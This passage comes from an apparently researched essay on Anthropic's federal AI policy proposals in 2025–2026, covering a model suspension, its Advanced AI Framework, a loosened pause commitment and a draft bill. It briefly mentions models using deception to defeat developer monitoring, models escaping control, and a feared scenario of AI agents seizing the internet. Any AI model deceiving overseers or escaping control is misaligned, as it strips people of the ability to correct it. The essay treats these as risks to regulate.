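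Mythos arguably met the condition that Anthropic had set in March 2025 for compulsory testing, since the government was treating the model as a national-security risk. Testing still did not become compulsory. The condition was so vague that officials could accept the evidence without requiring tests.

The order also covers a narrower range of dangers than the filing. It deals with cyberattacks, whereas most of Anthropic's evidence in March 2025 concerned biological weapons. The order has no provision on models that escape their developers' control. The Commerce Department, whose testing institute Anthropic had worked to preserve, has only a consulting role, through NIST, in the classified tests.

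Later that month the government took much stronger action against Anthropic. The company released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the model suspended. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department used an export-control directive that cited national security. The suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called the month's events an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight over frontier AI".

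Anthropic had long wanted tougher export controls, but on chips and certain weights, and aimed at China. The June directive showed that security powers could stop a risky model without a new safety law. It also showed a disadvantage of relying on those powers, since the government could act without the published tests and outside reviews that Anthropic had once wanted to put before regulators. Critics of government review had already warned in Platformer that officials could use such power to block models they considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

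### The return of loss of control and binding duties

Anthropic's requests to the federal government became much firmer in 2026. Its comment to CAISI that year dealt with AI agents that do harm without being hacked or misused. In June it published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals mainly for the federal government. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

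Under the framework, large developers would have to:

- test their models for all four risks and publish summaries of the results;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, including on substantially riskier models that they use only inside the company;
- hire a qualified independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and publish a review;
- protect their weights and training systems against outsiders and their own staff;
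- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against those who report to the government.

Deception, which had disappeared from the March 2025 filing, also reappears. Anthropic would require a report within 15 days if a model used deceptive techniques to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it would not count.

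Most of the duties from 2023 returned in some form, several in more detail, but registration of large training runs did not. Anthropic recommended testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, but presented the power to block a model's release as a set of "possible approaches" that lawmakers could combine, and suggested they might start with a lighter version. In its public summary, Anthropic stated more directly that the government should have the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

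OpenAI had published a federal proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls the two proposals "sharply different" on the main question, because Anthropic's would let a government agency stop a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's could not. Anthropic again differed from its competitors, and this time it was asking for duties that would bind them all.

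The 2025 wording is hard to credit for this. Anthropic justified the framework by what Mythos could do and by the speed of AI progress, and the state laws it had supported had already established plain disclosure in some places. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the stricter state proposals had failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Anthropic's *Policy*, a page setting out the company's priorities, lists laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois among those it backed. At most, the security language helped keep a federal testing body in existence until officials wanted one.

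### The weakened promise to pause

Anthropic loosened one of its own commitments while it was asking for stronger laws. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal framework that had been the model for its 2024 legislative proposals. The old policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

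The change left Anthropic under less restraint while the law was only a proposal, because the old promise had already been in effect. There is still a reasonable argument for the change, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and a law that binds everyone would avoid that problem.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the change in July, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. Anthropic led in five of the six areas graded. Its worst grade, a D+, was for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. OpenAI received the same grade in that area.

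The publisher is a non-profit institute that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Several of its seven reviewers share those concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. These views probably lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking, though reviewers may be more sympathetic to a company that writes often about catastrophe.

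The index is also a poor guide to Anthropic's federal requests. Policy engagement is one of 37 indicators, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's June proposal, so on 9 June at the earliest. The grades therefore reflect the weakened promise to pause but not the stronger requests to government.

### The slowdown call, the accord and the draft bill

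In September 2026 Amodei went much further in public than any of the 2025 filings had. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. CNA reports that he feared AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year. This was a warning about loss of control, and it had little to do with China or stolen weights.

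Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". On 29 September, however, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed an agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor for each company and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so the Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), describes it well. It included some of the outside checking Anthropic wanted but left out the legal duty, much as the 2025 testing agreements had.

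On 16 October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, which a spokesperson said represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft would require testing, public reporting and independent evaluation. News reports and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, suggest that the bill's power to stop a model is narrower than the framework's.

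| Issue | June 2026 framework | October 2026 draft bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that justify blocking a model | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model escaping its developer's control |
| Grounds for action | Significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate reports and evaluations | A foreseeable and imminent threat of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion |
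| Who decides | A government agency, or a court at its request | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The draft allows a model to be blocked only if the danger is imminent. In the June framework, imminent danger was a reason to let the agency act before a court had ruled, or to speed up the lawsuit. Depending on how the bill defines "imminent," a model that could help somebody develop a biological weapon over the next year might not qualify for blocking.

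The draft would also prevent every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. After the June suspension, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that protection. The restriction can also be defended on principle, because a judge's power to apply a published standard is harder to misuse than an official's broad emergency powers.

The provision on state laws exposed Anthropic to criticism it had avoided in March 2025, when OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption and Anthropic did not. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* compared the draft with the company's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two are consistent only if the bill counts as a strong federal law. Bullock, who had welcomed the Action Plan's testing section, called the draft "pretty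 reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House that summer.

Four days after the draft became public, Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as the developer that promoted safety, had "found itself on the defensive". Baker Botts cautioned in November that the text was an early, private draft and one of several proposals before Congress, which had not yet passed a federal law on AI.
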